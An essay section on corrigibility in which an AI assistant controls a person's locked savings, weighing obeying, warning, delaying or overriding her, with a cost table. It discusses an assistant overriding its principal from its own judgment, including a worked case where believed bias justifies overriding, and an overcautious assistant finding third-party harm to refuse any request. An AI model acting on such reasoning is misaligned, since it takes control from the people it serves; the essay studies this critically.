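### Bad orders and other people

The most serious objection to all these limits is that some orders are terrible. In another of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal sees a burglar and tells the AI to kill him. The AI warns that it couldn't undo this and suggests disabling the man instead. The principal insists, and the AI kills the burglar. Potham and Harms label this the correct behaviour for a corrigible AI. They also label an AI incorrigible if it asks why when told to kick a puppy, instead of doing it.

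They say no one should release such an AI without technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal says. Carey and Everitt similarly say that designers must restrict users' control where requests are harmful. That is sensible, but corrigibility then no longer governs the AI's actions alone. It also gives an overconfident assistant a new excuse to overrule Ana, since the assistant could class her withdrawal as a harm to her older self. The limits are safer if they name forbidden actions, such as killing someone or paying a known fraudster, which the AI can recognise without a theory of why the person is asking.

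Manipulated orders are harder to recognise. Suppose a man pretending to be from the police persuades Ana to move her savings to a "safe" account. She has heard the warning, disagrees with it, and sincerely wants to make the transfer. An assistant that always obeyed her would send her money to a thief. But an assistant may have evidence of fraud that doesn't depend on its opinion of her judgment, such as earlier reports about the receiving account. It could refuse that one payment and still release the money to her own current account for her to spend on anything else.

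People can also disagree with each other. When one of two principals orders the mass production of a drug and the other forbids it, Potham and Harms have the AI confirm that they really disagree and then not make the drug, because that option has the smaller impact. If Ana shared the account with her brother and he wanted to keep the lock, the option with the smaller impact would be less clear. It might be to release only what she had paid in. Potham and Harms also have the AI refuse when some of its principals order it to stop answering to another, because the person shut out could never correct that mistake.

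An objection can hurt people who have no say in it. If part of the locked money is a deposit that Ana holds for her tenant, her order to release everything would put his money at risk too. The rules in this section are meant to protect her control over her own affairs, and they give her no claim to his deposit. But almost any decision affects someone else a little, so an assistant that looked hard enough could find an affected third party for every request, perhaps the taxpayers who might one day have to support her.

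### Warning, delaying, stopping and overriding

An assistant that disagrees with Ana has several options short of refusing her. Suppose 100 savers ask for their money back. Thirty are acting on an impulse that will pass within a week. The other 70 have good reasons, and ten of those have a bill due that week. A saver loses 10 by getting money on an impulse, by needing the money and never getting it, or by missing a bill. Each of the 70 with good reasons also loses 0.2 by waiting a week, in addition to any loss from a missed bill. We also assume that a warning makes ten of the impulsive savers reconsider.

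| Response | Who loses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 30 impulsive savers | 300 |
| Warn, then release | 20 impulsive savers | 200 |
| Delay a week, then release to those who still ask | 10 with bills, and 70 who wait | 114 |
| Override | 70 with good reasons | 700 |

Delay does best here because it separates the impulsive savers from the others without the assistant having to guess who is impulsive. It would do worse than immediate release if 29 or more savers had bills due. The assistant could avoid most of the harm from delay by immediately paying anyone who says they have a bill. Even if five of the impulsive savers lied about having one, the total would fall to 62.

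The assistant can suspend the next payday transfer as soon as Ana objects, which is easy to reverse if she changes her mind, but this doesn't return the money she has already lost access to. Sometimes an AI also needs a moment to stop safely. Potham and Harms describe an AI that is painting a car when it receives a shutdown order. It asks only whether to stop at once or put the paint away first, and it accepts the answer. But an assistant that needed five years to stop safely would be overriding Ana's objection.

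A delay won't help with a lasting bias. If the 30 savers still wanted their money a week later, they would get it, and everyone would have waited for nothing. Overriding would then look better the more biased savers there were. An assistant that believed 87 of the 100 were biased would estimate the loss from overriding at 130 and from immediate release at 870, so it would override. That belief may be what the savers are objecting to, so the designers have to rule out overriding in advance if they want the limit to hold.

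They could make an exception for people who ask for one. If Ana told the assistant in January to refuse her during the summer sales, then by refusing her in July it would be following one of her instructions over another. She could also have set terms, such as requiring the assistant to pay any repair bill at once and release the rest of the money if she still wants it after a week. The garage would then be paid by Friday, whatever the assistant thought of her reasons.
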